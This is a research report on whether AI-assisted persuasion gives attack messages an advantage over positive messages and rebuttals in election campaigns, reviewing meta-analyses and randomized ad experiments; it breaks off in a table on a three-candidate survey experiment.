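# Does AI persuasion favor attack over defense in political contests?

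## What counts as attack, defense and advantage

Election campaigns try to raise support for their own candidate and lower support for the opponent. Political scientists call the second activity negative campaigning, and since the 1990s they have argued over whether it wins votes. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, lets campaigns do both faster. It may also help attackers more than it helps the candidates they attack. This claim combines several hypotheses, so a study can confirm one even if the others are false.

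In a hypothetical race for an open state senate seat, Ortiz, a school principal, faces Lind, a county commissioner. Ortiz's campaign pays for access to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and converse. A staff member could ask it for a thirty-second script about Lind's vote to close the county hospital or about Ortiz's plan to reopen it. If Lind attacks first by accusing Ortiz of taking money from a hospital chain, the staff member could ask for a reply. The model will produce any of these in under a minute, but that doesn't show which would help Ortiz most.

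*As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that many candidates this year are using AI both to boost their own image and to portray opponents unfavorably. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) describes an ad from Ken Paxton's US Senate campaign in Texas in which an AI-generated James Talarico sits at a desk and rewrites the Book of Genesis.

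### Kinds of message

An attack message criticizes an opposing candidate or party. A positive message promotes its sponsor without criticizing the opponent, and a contrast message promotes the sponsor and criticizes the opponent. The sponsor is the candidate the message is meant to help, even if a party or an outside group pays for it. The target is the candidate the message criticizes.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising in the United States, sorts television ads similarly. Coders using its codebook, in *Political Advertising in 2022* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2025), record whether an ad's primary purpose is to promote a candidate, attack one or contrast the two. For a contrast ad, they also record whether it finishes by promoting or attacking. They agreed on tone about 90 percent of the time, which is good for this kind of judgment but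 still leaves a fair number of ads in dispute. The project's *GOP Candidates More Negative than Democrats* (2018) used a more mechanical rule, based on which candidates appear in the ad. Under that rule, an ad promoting a candidate's opposition to President Trump was positive if it left out the candidate's actual opponent.

Contrast messages are common enough to need their own category. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) counted broadcast airings in federal races during the last two months of the 2024 campaign. Candidates aired their own contrast ads about 485,000 times, positive ads 445,000 times and pure attacks 375,000 times. An experiment that compares only pure attacks with positive messages therefore omits the type that candidates themselves aired most.

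A rebuttal is a reply by the target of an attack or the target's allies. A message counts as a rebuttal because of its place in an exchange, whatever its tone. Lind might answer the hospital charge by explaining the vote or by calling Ortiz a liar, and a coder who saw only the ad calling Ortiz a liar would classify it as an attack. A correction also disputes a claim, but it often comes from a third party such as a fact-checker. Lind can also defend by ignoring the charge and running positive ads.

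Most of the research on attacks uses the word "negative", which scholars and voters understand differently. The political scientist John Geer defined negativity in 2006 as "any criticism levelled by one candidate against another during a campaign", and *Negative campaigning and its consequences* (Haselmayer, 2019) treats this as the common definition. It includes even a calm and accurate remark about Lind's voting record. According to Allen and Stevens (2021), scholars now appear to agree that the definition should not assume negativity is bad, and that research should determine whether it is. Many voters, however, use the word to mean that a message is bad. According to Haselmayer, most voters disapprove only of negative messages that lack substance, dwell on a candidate's apolitical traits or use extreme language.

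Lee Sigelman and Mark Kugler proposed in 2003 that this mismatch might explain why studies of negative campaigning kept producing inconclusive results. According to Wikisum's *Why is research on the effects of negative campaigning so inconclusive*, a student summary of their article, they compared what voters said about the 1998 races for governor in California, Georgia and Illinois with a coding of the news coverage and ads. Voters disagreed about how negative a campaign was, partly along party lines, and their perceptions did not match the scholars' coding. In *Rethinking the Concept of Negativity*, Lipsitz and Geer (2017) showed 17,400 Americans and nearly 100 scholars presidential ads from 2012. They traced the mismatch to partisan loyalty and to whether viewers thought an ad was fair and truthful.

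Public perceptions of negativity do respond to a campaign's real tone, according to research summarized by The Journalist's Resource, and voters can call a campaign negative while still finding it informative. Scholars differ on what counts as negative. In *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models*, Hartman and Törnberg (2026) tested AI classifiers against two sets of human-labeled posts, one of which used a much stricter definition of "negative" than the other.

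This report uses "attack message" in the broad scholarly sense, which covers both fair criticism of an opponent's vote and a smear. The Wesleyan Media Project (2020) noted evidence that sponsoring negative messages hurts candidates, but also that people often see policy criticism as helpful. An experiment on "attacks" will therefore probably find more damage to the sponsor if it tests only vicious personal attacks than if it tests policy criticism.

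### Measuring what a message does

Polls taken before and after a message cannot isolate its effect, because other events in the same period can also change opinions. Researchers instead randomly assign people to see either the message or something irrelevant. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the message.

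*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this type with 5,198 people. Participants watched an unrelated video, watched a human advocate, or chatted with an AI that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot moved answers by 0.363 points on a five-point scale right after the conversation and by 0.206 points five weeks later. Support for the tuition policy itself rose by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 at the later survey.

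A percentage-point effect is the difference between the treated and control groups on a 0–100 attitude scale or in vote share. It is easy to read, but many studies use scales of other lengths. To compare them, researchers compute a standardized effect size:

d = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose voters rate Lind from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and an attack lowers the average rating from 50 to 45. That 5-point drop gives a d of −0.2. If voters agreed more about Lind and the standard deviation were 10, the same drop would give a d of −0.5, so a reader who knows only d cannot tell how many points a candidate lost.

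The answer also depends on the control group. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, by Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, pooled studies that compared negative messages with positive, neutral or less negative ones. An attack can be more effective than an unrelated video but do no better than a good positive ad.

### Net effect and attack advantage

An attack can hurt the candidate who makes it. Backlash is a fall in the sponsor's own standing caused by the sponsor's attack. Haselmayer describes the decision to attack as a calculation that the damage to the target will exceed the risk of alienating potential supporters. A measure of success has to include both sides of that calculation:

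Net effect = change in the sponsor's standing − change in the target's standing

Suppose Ortiz's hospital ad lowers opinions of Lind by 6 points and of Ortiz by 3. Lind's rebuttal then restores 4 of the 6 points and leaves opinions of Ortiz unchanged.

| Moment | Change for Ortiz (sponsor) | Change for Lind (target) | Net effect for Ortiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the attack | −3 | −6 | +3 |
| After the rebuttal | −3 | −2 | −1 |

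Lind is still 2 points down, so a study that tracked only the target would correctly show that the attack did lasting damage. But Ortiz is worse off against Lind than before the ad ran. The example is plausible, since Lau and colleagues found no reliable net gain for attackers in the research up to 2006.

Attacking is the better choice only if it has a larger net effect than anything else the campaign could have done with the money.

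Attack advantage = net effect of the attack − net effect of a comparable positive message

If an ad about Ortiz's reopening plan would have raised Ortiz by 2 points and left Lind unchanged, its net effect is +2. The attack advantage is then 3 − 2, or +1, before the rebuttal. After the rebuttal it is −1 − 2, or −3, assuming the positive ad's gain holds and Lind does not answer it. That assumption favors the positive ad, so a fair test would let the opponent reply to either ad. In studies of rebuttals that have no positive message for comparison, the attack advantage means only the attack's net effect after the reply, which here is −1.

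The arithmetic works for a contest between two candidates. Haselmayer points out that the usual theories of attack strategy come from the American two-party system and assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. With a third candidate in the race, voters who leave Lind may choose that candidate instead of Ortiz, so Ortiz could gain on Lind and still lose the election.

Both formulas apply equally to messages written without AI, so an attack advantage in AI-written messages does not by itself show that AI favors attack. The advantage has to be larger with AI than without it. If human writers produce attacks with a net effect of +3 and positive messages with +2, and a model raises both to +4, the model has made attacks stronger but eliminated their advantage over positive messages.

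### Three ways AI could favor attack

The most direct advantage attack could have is in persuasion per message, with an AI-written attack shifting a voter further toward its sponsor than an AI-written positive message would. Only an experiment that includes both kinds of message and measures opinion of both candidates can show this. Chen and colleagues' experiment could not, because its messages argued about policies and involved no candidates.

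AI could also make attacks cheaper or carry them to more people, even if each one persuades no better than before. Bonn (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads*, reports that AI-generated ads are cheaper, but that saving applies to positive ads too. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes the White House posting AI-made content that boosts President Trump alongside content that blasts his critics. Cost favors attack only if AI saves more on attacks than on positive ads. It plausibly might, because a campaign can film its own candidate without AI but needs synthetic video to show the opponent in an embarrassing scene that the opponent would never agree to act out.

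Chen and colleagues found that chatbots and campaign ads persuaded people about equally well once people were exposed to them, but their estimated costs differed. Each persuaded voter cost $48 to $74 with the chatbot and $100 with ads. The ad figure assumes a cost of 5 cents per view and one voter persuaded per 2,000 views. That figure is fragile because it assumes that ads keep only 1 percent of the effect they had in the survey, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. The median expert consulted for the study expected ads to keep about 14 percent, which would lower their cost to roughly $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot would also have more trouble reaching voters, because people have to agree to talk to it.

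The remaining possibility is an advantage in time. Attacks may spread before the target can answer, or their effects may outlast the answer. In a belief echo, for example, damage to attitudes remains after a person accepts that the claim was false. The researcher Zelly Martin also told PolitiFact (2026) that rebutting false stories will take up time that candidates need for promoting their own message. But a model that drafts an attack in a minute can draft a rebuttal just as quickly, so it isn't obvious which side AI's speed favors. A test would have to follow an exchange over days or weeks and vary how soon the reply arrives.

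Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Say an attack gains Ortiz 1 net point with each voter it reaches and a positive ad gains 2, but the attack costs 2 cents per voter and the positive ad 8. With $1,000, Ortiz can reach 50,000 voters with the attack or 12,500 with the positive ad. The attack then produces twice the total movement despite being weaker per voter, so Ortiz would choose the wrong ad by relying on an experiment that measured persuasion per message. A low cost per voter can also hurt the attacker. If Lind's rebuttal reaches the same voters and turns the attack's net effect to −1, as in the hospital example, then reaching 50,000 people instead of 12,500 makes Ortiz's loss four times as large.

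## The meta-analyses of negative campaigning

Political consultants have long believed that attacks win elections, but the campaign stories used to support this are weak evidence. A favorite example is the 1988 presidential race, in which George H.W. Bush came from 10 points behind to beat Michael Dukakis after running memorable attack ads. But according to John Geer, Dukakis attacked as early and as often as Bush did, and Bush had closed the gap before the attacks began. There are also counterexamples, such as the 2005 New Jersey governor's race, for which the consultants behind the 2004 "Swift Boat" ads against John Kerry made an ad in which the Democrat's ex-wife criticized him. According to Lau and colleagues, the ad backfired and helped turn a close race into a runaway Democratic win.

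In their 1999 meta-analysis, *The Effects of Negative Political Advertisements*, Lau, Sigelman and colleagues pooled 123 findings from 52 studies and concluded that attack ads appeared no more effective than positive ones. Lau, Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner reached the same conclusion in 2007, when the literature had grown to 111 studies and 294 findings. Both analyses predate generative AI, so they give a baseline for attacks that people wrote.

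### How the pooling worked

Lau and colleagues included a finding only if it came from a real or hypothetical election in which the tone of the messages varied, so every finding compares more negative material with less negative material. They left out product advertising and news reports of politicians' wrongdoing, and they generally accepted each study's own definition of "negative". Because researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished, the team also wrote to about 275 scholars to ask for studies they might have missed.

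They then converted every result to d. Surveys and election returns rarely offer a treated and a control group to compare, so for many of those they used a substitute:

d = 2t ÷ √df

Here t is the statistic that tests whether an estimate differs from zero, and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations. A t of 2 in a survey of 1,600 people gives a d of 0.1. The formula puts surveys and experiments on one scale, but it does not make a correlation causal. If losing candidates attack more, the converted figure will make attacks look harmful even if they are not.

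A plain average would give a laboratory study of 24 people as much weight as a survey of 6,000, even though chance distorts small samples more. To correct for this sampling error, the team weighted each finding by its number of participants, n:

average d = Σ(n × d) ÷ Σn

Weighting studies by sample size can greatly change the average effect. David Bullock's 1994 experiment with 451 prospective jurors found that attack ads lowered ratings of the target by 1.40 standard deviations compared with positive ads. Kim Fridkin and Patrick Kenney's 2004 analysis of 6,110 survey respondents found differences of only 0.03 and 0.07 for two kinds of attack, or 0.05 on average. The unweighted average of the two studies is 0.73, but weighting by sample size reduces it to 0.14.

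The last correction is for measurement error. When people answer a vague question somewhat at random, any real difference looks smaller than it is. The standard remedy divides d by the square root of the measure's reliability, a number between 0 and 1, so a reliability of 0.64 would turn a d of 0.11 into 0.14. Most studies did not report reliability, so Lau and colleagues had to assume values, a step they call "somewhat arbitrary" but reasonable.

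### Feelings and votes

The table gives the main results from 2007, with standard errors in parentheses. An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Findings | Uncorrected d | Corrected for sampling error | Also corrected for measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the ad | 21 | 0.28 (0.17) | 0.28 (0.10) | 0.35 (0.12) |
| Knowledge about the campaign | 15 | 0.05 (0.02) | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.07 (0.02) |
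| Feeling toward the target | 31 | 0.29 (0.09) | 0.11 (0.06) | 0.14 (0.07) |
| Feeling toward the sponsor | 40 | −0.37 (0.09) | −0.16 (0.06) | −0.21 (0.08) |
| Net feeling | 10 | −0.28 (0.46) | −0.04 (0.14) | −0.13 (0.27) |
| Vote intention | 27 | −0.03 (0.14) | −0.01 (0.06) | −0.02 (0.08) |
| Actual vote | 16 | −0.14 (0.06) | −0.03 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.03) |

For feelings and votes, a positive number means a result in the sponsor's favor. The 0.14 for the target therefore means people liked the target less after an attack, and the −0.21 for the sponsor means they liked the sponsor less too. For memory and knowledge, a positive number means people remembered attacks better or learned more from negative campaigns.

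Attacks had some of the effects that consultants expect. People remembered them somewhat better, and in 22 of the 31 findings on targets, people thought less of the target. But in 33 of the 40 findings on sponsors, people thought less of the sponsor too. Correcting for sampling error shrinks both effects by more than half, because many of the largest effects came from small studies, while large studies tended to find little effect.

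The two corrected averages come from partly different sets of studies, so subtracting one from the other (0.14 − 0.21, a net loss of 0.07 for the sponsor) doesn't give a reliable net effect. If the researchers who asked about sponsors happened to use nastier ads, the gap between the averages would reflect their choice of ads. The ten findings that measured net feeling directly average −0.13, with a standard error so large that the true figure could be well above or below zero.

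The sponsor figure may also overstate backlash. Suppose a positive ad raises Ortiz's rating by 3 points and an attack on Lind leaves it unchanged. A study that compared the two ads would record the attack as 3 points worse for Ortiz, even though it did not lower Ortiz's rating. That is the right comparison for a campaign choosing between the ads. But the pooled average for net feeling mixes studies that compare attacks with positive messages, which measure the attack advantage, with studies that compare attacks with neutral messages, which measure only the attack's net effect.

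Votes matter more to a campaign than ratings. Of the 43 findings on votes and vote intentions, only 12 favored the sponsor. Five of those were appreciable, but five losses of similar size offset them. An earlier meta-analysis by Allen and Burrell (2002) had similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of Political Advertising* (Benoit, Leshner and Chattopadhyay, 2007) reports that it found a correlation of −0.15 between attacking and opinion of the sponsor, but only 0.058 between attacking and opinion of the target.

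### Turnout and trust

An attack could still win an election by keeping the target's supporters at home. In 1994 Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues estimated that negative campaigning cut turnout by 5 percent, which prompted many follow-up studies. Lau and colleagues found no general effect on turnout across 57 tests. The average effect was −0.07 before corrections and 0.02 after them, and neither differs reliably from zero. *Negative campaigning and electoral mobilization* (2025) found that turnout in 13 German state elections was higher where the overall tone of the campaign was negative.

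Total turnout could stay the same even if one side loses voters. Nine studies in the 2007 analysis weakly suggested that negative campaigns bring partisans to the polls and discourage independents from voting, but the pattern was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, attacks would help the candidate with more committed supporters and hurt one who depends on independents.

The evidence of harm to politics in general is more consistent. Negative campaigning slightly lowered trust in government (−0.07 after both corrections) and political efficacy (−0.04), the sense that one can understand and influence politics. The more negative ads people saw, the larger the losses. Lau and colleagues caution that news coverage of the ads may be more to blame than the ads themselves. These losses don't count toward an attack advantage, since they benefit neither candidate. But large numbers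 of cheap AI-made attacks could do some damage even if they changed no votes.

### No average advantage is not no effect

Attack ads and positive ads could perform equally well because both persuade or because neither does. To find out which, Benoit and colleagues pooled only studies that had a control group or measured opinion before and after the ads. Exposure to political ads correlated with attitudes toward the candidates at 0.17 and with vote choice at 0.19, which correspond to a d of roughly 0.35 and 0.39. The vote figure comes from three samples totaling 1,067 people, and results varied more between studies than chance would explain. Still, the results suggest that both kinds of ad can work. Lind cannot safely ignore Ortiz's hospital ad, even if a positive ad might have helped Ortiz as much.

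The 2007 results also leave room for an advantage too small for the studies to detect. Two standard errors on either side of the corrected estimate for vote intention give a range from −0.18 to 0.14. In an evenly split race, the standard deviation of individual votes is 50 percentage points, so the upper end would be worth 7 points to the attacker. The range for actual votes is narrower, from −0.10 to 0.02. Even there, if the figures describe individual votes, the upper end is a gain of 1 point, enough to decide a close election. (Some of these studies used whole elections' vote shares, for which the conversion differs.)

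The results are most uncertain for net feeling, the outcome closest to the attack advantage. Of the ten findings on net feeling, three moderately favored the sponsor, six were near zero and one showed a very large loss for the sponsor. Judging by the sample sizes that Lau and colleagues list, about three-quarters of the people included in the average came from a single analysis of presidential election surveys by Larry Bartels. As a check, the team reduced the influence of the largest samples, which moved the sampling-corrected estimate from −0.04 to −0.16 and more than doubled its standard error.

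Other studies on their list reported feelings toward each candidate separately, and a rough comparison of the two changes within each study gives results that are just as mixed. In Bullock's experiment, the target lost 1.40 and the attacker lost 1.52, a small net loss for the attacker. A survey of 297 residents of Columbia, Missouri, covered a campaign in which only one candidate ran a prominent negative ad. It found that the target lost 0.92 and the attacker lost 0.67, a net gain for the attacker. In an experiment with 754 people on the 1998 Taipei mayoral election, neither candidate's rating moved by more than 0.04.

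Vote measures partly make up for this weakness. A choice between two candidates already combines a voter's opinions of both, and there are 43 findings on votes, compared with ten on net feeling. The case against an average attack advantage therefore rests mainly on the vote findings.

### Different kinds of attack

An average effect of zero could also mean that some attacks work well and others backfire. In 1999, Lau and colleagues rejected eleven hypotheses about when attacks might have significant effects. In 2007, they tested whether results depended on the comparison message, the number of ads, the research design, the type of participants, the use of real candidates or real ads, the medium or the researchers' academic discipline. None of these consistently changed the effects on feelings, votes or turnout. Attacks also didn't work better for one party than the other, or for challengers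 than for incumbents.

Most of those features describe how researchers ran a study and reveal little about whether an attack was fair, relevant or vicious. Critics of the meta-analyses think these differences matter most. *The dimensions of negative messages* (Fridkin and Kenney, 2008) reports an experiment with nearly 700 people in which an attack's civility and relevance changed how people judged the target's character and positions. Their *Variability in Citizens' Reactions to Different Types of Negative Campaigns* (2011) combined a survey of 1,045 people in 21 Senate races in 2006 with data on the ads and news coverage in those races. It found that attacks that were both relevant and uncivil had the strongest effects, especially on people with little tolerance for negative politics.

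The Journalist's Resource, in a summary of the 2011 study, reports that the researchers coded 47 percent of the negative ads in those races as uncivil and 88 percent as relevant. Strong partisans and people with a deep interest in the campaign tolerated negativity better, and it changed their opinions less. Incumbents who made attacks that were both irrelevant and uncivil lost standing themselves, while challengers faced a milder backlash. In an interview for ASU Now's *ASU professors 'take aim' at attack advertising* (2019), Fridkin said that uncivil ads on side issues may discourage people who are least tolerant of negativity from voting.

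Even though the hospital is plainly relevant, the harshest ad about it could do the most damage to Lind and still hurt Ortiz more. The finding about relevant, uncivil attacks concerns only opinions of the target. *Hostile Campaign Rhetoric and Electoral Outcomes* (2026) gives some reason to worry about a backlash against Ortiz. It used three language models to rate the rhetoric in elections for governor from 2010 to 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in incivility or character attacks went with a vote share about 2.5 to 3 percentage points lower. The researchers warn that their data support only limited causal conclusions, and the result does not apply to calm criticism of an opponent's record.

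Who pays for an attack may matter too, although researchers disagree about how. Benoit and colleagues suggested that voters may not blame a candidate for ads by outside groups, which would let the candidate escape backlash. But Wang, Lewis and Schweidel found that a 1 percent increase in a candidate's own negative advertising raised that candidate's vote share by 0.015 percent, while negative ads from political action committees, which raise and spend money to influence elections, did not raise it, according to Emory Business. They suspect that voters find candidates more credible than committees.

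### Candidates choose when to attack

Studies of real campaigns can also underestimate how much attacks help candidates who were already losing. Suppose Ortiz trails by 8 points in September, starts attacking and loses by 4. A researcher who compares candidates who attacked with those who did not will count Ortiz as an attacker who lost, although the attacks may have halved the deficit.

Adjusting for the polls solves only part of this. A researcher who ignores the September polls misses the reason Ortiz attacked. But the October polls already reflect the September attacks, so adjusting for the October polls too removes some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. In *A Framework for Dynamic Causal Inference in Political Science* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Blackwell adapted methods from biostatistics, where the same problem arises when doctors change a treatment as a patient's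 condition changes. Using data from Senate and governor's races between 2002 and 2006, Blackwell found that negative advertising helped nonincumbent Democrats and hurt Democratic incumbents. The 2007 meta-analysis had found no such difference between incumbents and challengers. The study of hostile rhetoric in governor's races adjusts for mid-campaign polls, so it may have the problem Blackwell describes.

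To make the comparison fairer, Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, studied viewers whom candidates had not chosen to target. Television markets cross state lines, so an ad aimed at New Hampshire also reaches viewers in Massachusetts, whose primary comes later. Using surveys of more than 800,000 people from 2000 to 2016, they found that positive and negative ads both helped the candidate who ran them, and negative ads helped more.

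The *Online Appendix* by Bird and Peress (2025) estimates the effects of ads in the 2000 Democratic primary between Al Gore and Bill Bradley. 1,000 gross rating points of positive ads, or roughly ten viewings per person, raised either candidate's vote share by an estimated 1.5 points. The same amount of attack advertising raised the attacker's share by about 2.5 points. In a two-candidate race, this means attack ads shifted the margin by about 2 points more than positive ads did.

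This is a real attack advantage, but it comes from contests within one party, where voters can't choose by party loyalty. Primaries also often have more than two serious candidates, and attacks in those races can backfire in a way that the two-candidate arithmetic doesn't account for. Bird and Peress found that only candidates who were polling well lost support when rivals attacked them. Weaker candidates typically gained support, apparently because being attacked made them look like serious contenders.

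Lau and colleagues have a good reply to the objection about timing. Experimenters decide at random who sees an attack, so a candidate's desperation cannot distort their results, and in the 2007 analysis the estimated effects on votes did not differ consistently by research design. If attacks had a large average advantage that only strategic timing concealed, experiments should have revealed it. A smaller objection remains, because real campaigns attack when they think they have good material, whereas an experimenter may assign an attack that no competent campaign would have run. The average attack studied could therefore be no better than a positive ad even if the attacks that campaigns choose to run are better.

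### Newer evidence

The studies in the 2007 analysis date from mid-2006 or earlier, before social media became a major channel for campaign advertising. Their age does not show that the results have changed, and the results had already held when the literature doubled between 1999 and 2007. Bird and Peress note that voters' growing attachment to party may limit the effect of any ad in a general election, whether attack or positive.

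Nobody appears to have repeated the full meta-analysis since. A review by the Polarization Research Lab, an academic research group, still relies on the 2007 figures and firmly concludes that negative campaigning does not work. Its claim that later research generally confirms those figures is too strong, given the results from Blackwell and from Bird and Peress. The newer meta-analyses that Bird and Peress cite cover only experiments. One, covering 59 experiments, found no significant difference between positive and negative ads. Another, covering 146, found some evidence that positive ads did worse and contrast ads did better.

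## Large randomized tests of campaign ads

Each of the two newer meta-analyses that Bird and Peress cite covers a long series of experiments with nearly the same design. The ads came from real campaigns, which answers the objection that experimenters may test attacks no competent campaign would run.

### The 2016 presidential ads

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. They chose ads that campaigns were spending heavily on or that were in the news. They ran the tests in 29 weeks between March and Election Day, each time with a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans from the polling firm YouGov. In most weeks, they randomly assigned each person to watch one campaign ad, a second one, both, or only a car insurance commercial.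 Everyone then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote.

The average ad moved opinion of the candidate it was about by 0.049 scale points in the intended direction, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true average could be zero. These are the effects of one extra ad during a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. A full advertising campaign could have a much larger effect if each further viewing adds to it. The experiments didn't test this, but ads worked about as well in battleground states, where people see far more of them, as elsewhere.

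Attack ads did slightly worse than promotional ads on favorability, by 0.017 scale points (standard error 0.046), but better on vote choice, by 2.8 percentage points (standard error 1.6). Coppock and colleagues conclude that the two kinds work about equally well. That fits the favorability result, but the vote result is much less certain. The range within two standard errors is −0.4 to 6.0 points, which includes both no difference and an attack advantage several times as large as the average ad's effect.

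Neither figure exactly matches the attack advantage defined earlier. The researchers measured how ads attacking Donald Trump changed opinions of him and how ads promoting Hillary Clinton changed opinions of her. The favorability comparison therefore leaves out any backlash against Clinton for attacking. The vote measure includes part of that backlash, since a person annoyed by Clinton's attack is less likely to stop supporting Trump. The mix of ads was also uneven, with 30 attacking Trump and only 3 promoting him.

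The series also shows how easily a single experiment can mislead. Only four of the 59 experiments had results clearly distinguishable from zero, and in three of those the ad backfired. If journals had published only those four, scholars would probably have come up with theories about why ads backfire, even though the results of all 59 varied no more than chance would produce in samples of this size.

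### Campaigns' own tests

Many campaigns now run their own randomized ad tests and keep the results private. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an archive of these tests from Swayable, a company that tests ads. The archive covers 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, with 617 video ads by 51 campaigns and about 500,000 participants. Every ad supported a Democrat or opposed a Republican. The researchers received every test that met their criteria, so campaigns could not withhold unfavorable results. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the other four did the analysis.

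Participants watched either a campaign ad or a public service announcement on a topic such as texting while driving. When a survey asked about both candidates, the researchers reverse-scored support for the Republican and averaged it with support for the Democrat. The change in this average is half the net effect, so it includes any backlash, which the 2016 experiments left out.

| Races | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) |
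|---|---|---|
| 2018, all offices | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The last column estimates how much the ads' effects differ after removing sampling error. (The article's text gives 1.5 for 2018, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.) Across the three groups, the standard deviation is about half the average effect, so an ad is often 50 percent more persuasive than average, or 50 percent less.

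Campaigns would find it useful to know in advance which ads will succeed. Research assistants coded each ad's tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts, production quality and other features that scholars or consultants consider important. Positive ads appeared weak and contrast ads strong, but these patterns did not hold in all three groups of races, so tone was not a reliable guide. Only how "pushy" an ad was consistently predicted success, and only for favorability. The assistants also often disagreed about which ads were pushy.

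Features that went with more effective ads in 2018 did not do so in the 2020 races below the presidential level. Even combined, the main features explained at most 39 percent of the variation in the ads' effects on votes, and in one group of races they explained none of it.

This does not prove that tone makes no difference, because campaigns chose the tone of their own ads. If campaigns attack when the opponent has a scandal and run positive ads when their own candidate is popular, both kinds of ad would perform well on average, even though each campaign would have done worse with the other tone. The archive also has no Republican ads, so it can't show whether attacks work equally well for both parties.

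### Why it pays to test many ads

Even if neither attacks nor positive messages win on average, a campaign can gain by making several ads, testing them and airing the one that scores best. Suppose the true effects of possible ads follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation τ, and each test has a standard error of σ. The expected true effect of the top-scoring ad is then

expected effect = μ + c × τ² ÷ √(τ² + σ²)

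Here c is how many standard deviations above the average the highest of several random draws usually falls, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.25 for 50. In the 2020 races for offices below president, μ was 1.2 and τ was 0.5. If σ is 1, the best-scoring of 10 ads has an expected effect of 1.54 points, 29 percent better than an untested ad. Perfect tests would raise that to 1.97. Noisy tests gain less because the winner is often a mediocre ad that scored well by chance.

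Hewitt and colleagues simulated how much a typical Senate campaign should spend on making and testing alternative ads. They assumed that an ad costs $15,000 to produce, a test costs $2.50 per participant, and television advertising without testing costs $200 per vote gained. Campaigns did best when they spent 10 to 13 percent of their media budget on making and testing alternatives. Testing added about 15,000 votes to the 25,000 a $5 million campaign would have gained without it, but only about 1,600 to the 5,000 a $1 million campaign would have gained. The simulation assumes that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between a survey and real television, where a single viewing has roughly a hundredth of the effect. The researchers knew of no test of that assumption.

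At the simulation's prices, making 10 ads and testing each on 1,000 people costs $175,000, most of it for production. If AI cut production to a hypothetical $1,000 per ad, the same budget would pay for making and testing 50. The winning ad's expected effect would rise only modestly, from 1.54 to 1.70 points, because each additional draft is less likely to beat the best one so far. A poor campaign might benefit more, because it could make and test 10 ads for $35,000. These estimates assume that AI drafts are as good as human ones and as different from each other, since testing many similar ads would add little.

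Using AI to draft many ads helps positive ads in the same way, so it favors attacks only under further conditions. It might do so if attacks vary more in their effects than positive ads, with some persuading strongly and others backfiring. Suppose both kinds average 1.2 points, but the standard deviation is 0.8 for attacks and 0.4 for positive ads. With 10 drafts of each, the best-scoring attack would beat the best-scoring positive ad by about 0.5 points. With 50 drafts, its lead would be about 0.8. AI could then widen an attack advantage without improving the average attack. It is an open question whether attacks do vary more, because the main results of both large studies give the spread only for all ads together.

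Swayable, which has an obvious interest in promoting tests, reports in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that the top 10 percent of the ads it tested could persuade people whatever the topic.

### Personal attacks in British leaflets

Contrast messages looked promising in the American archive, but a British experiment shows they can also backfire. Duggan, Milazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Personal attacks or policy debates?*, showed 1,664 people leaflets from two fictional candidates for Parliament, one Labour and one Conservative. The incumbent's leaflet was neutral. The challenger's leaflet always praised the challenger, and in three-quarters of the treatments it also criticized the incumbent's policies, personal background or both. The personal attacks were mild by American standards and portrayed the incumbent as part of an out-of-touch elite, a common theme in real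 British leaflets.

The experiment measures the attack advantage directly because the comparison leaflet was a positive message and participants rated both candidates. Criticizing the incumbent's policies didn't change opinion of either candidate, so the advantage was about zero. Personal attacks lowered opinion of the challenger without hurting the incumbent, and may have helped the incumbent. The backlash came mainly from people who supported neither party on the leaflets, whose votes a challenger needs in a close seat.

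A follow-up with 300 people helps explain why the attack failed. They thought less of candidates who had gone to Oxford or spent their careers in politics, but many thought it uncivil and irrelevant for an opponent to bring this up. The experiment tested only one exposure to fictional candidates, so voters might react differently to repeated attacks or to a real candidate they already knew and liked.

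### When a third candidate gains

Voters who turn against both the sponsor and the target of an attack may choose someone else. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, tested this during the 2015 race for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, an Italian town of about 55,000 people. Volunteers for one challenger took a positive message to 18 randomly chosen voting precincts and a message criticizing the incumbent to 18 others. The main rival challenger's vote share was 3.7 percentage points higher where volunteers delivered the attack, with a standard error of 1.8. The attacker and the incumbent each did less than a point worse there, differences too small to distinguish from chance with only 36 precincts.

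Some of the shift may have been tactical. The attacker finished a distant third, so a voter who wanted the incumbent out had good reason to back the stronger challenger. To remove that motive, Galasso and colleagues ran survey experiments with 2,971 people about an election in an imaginary town. Actors played the candidates, who had no party labels. In the three-candidate version, participants learned that all three candidates had similar chances of winning. The challenger's video contained a positive message, a calm attack on the incumbent, or the same attack with shouting and fists on the table.

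| Race and challenger's message | Challenger | Incumbent | Third candidate |
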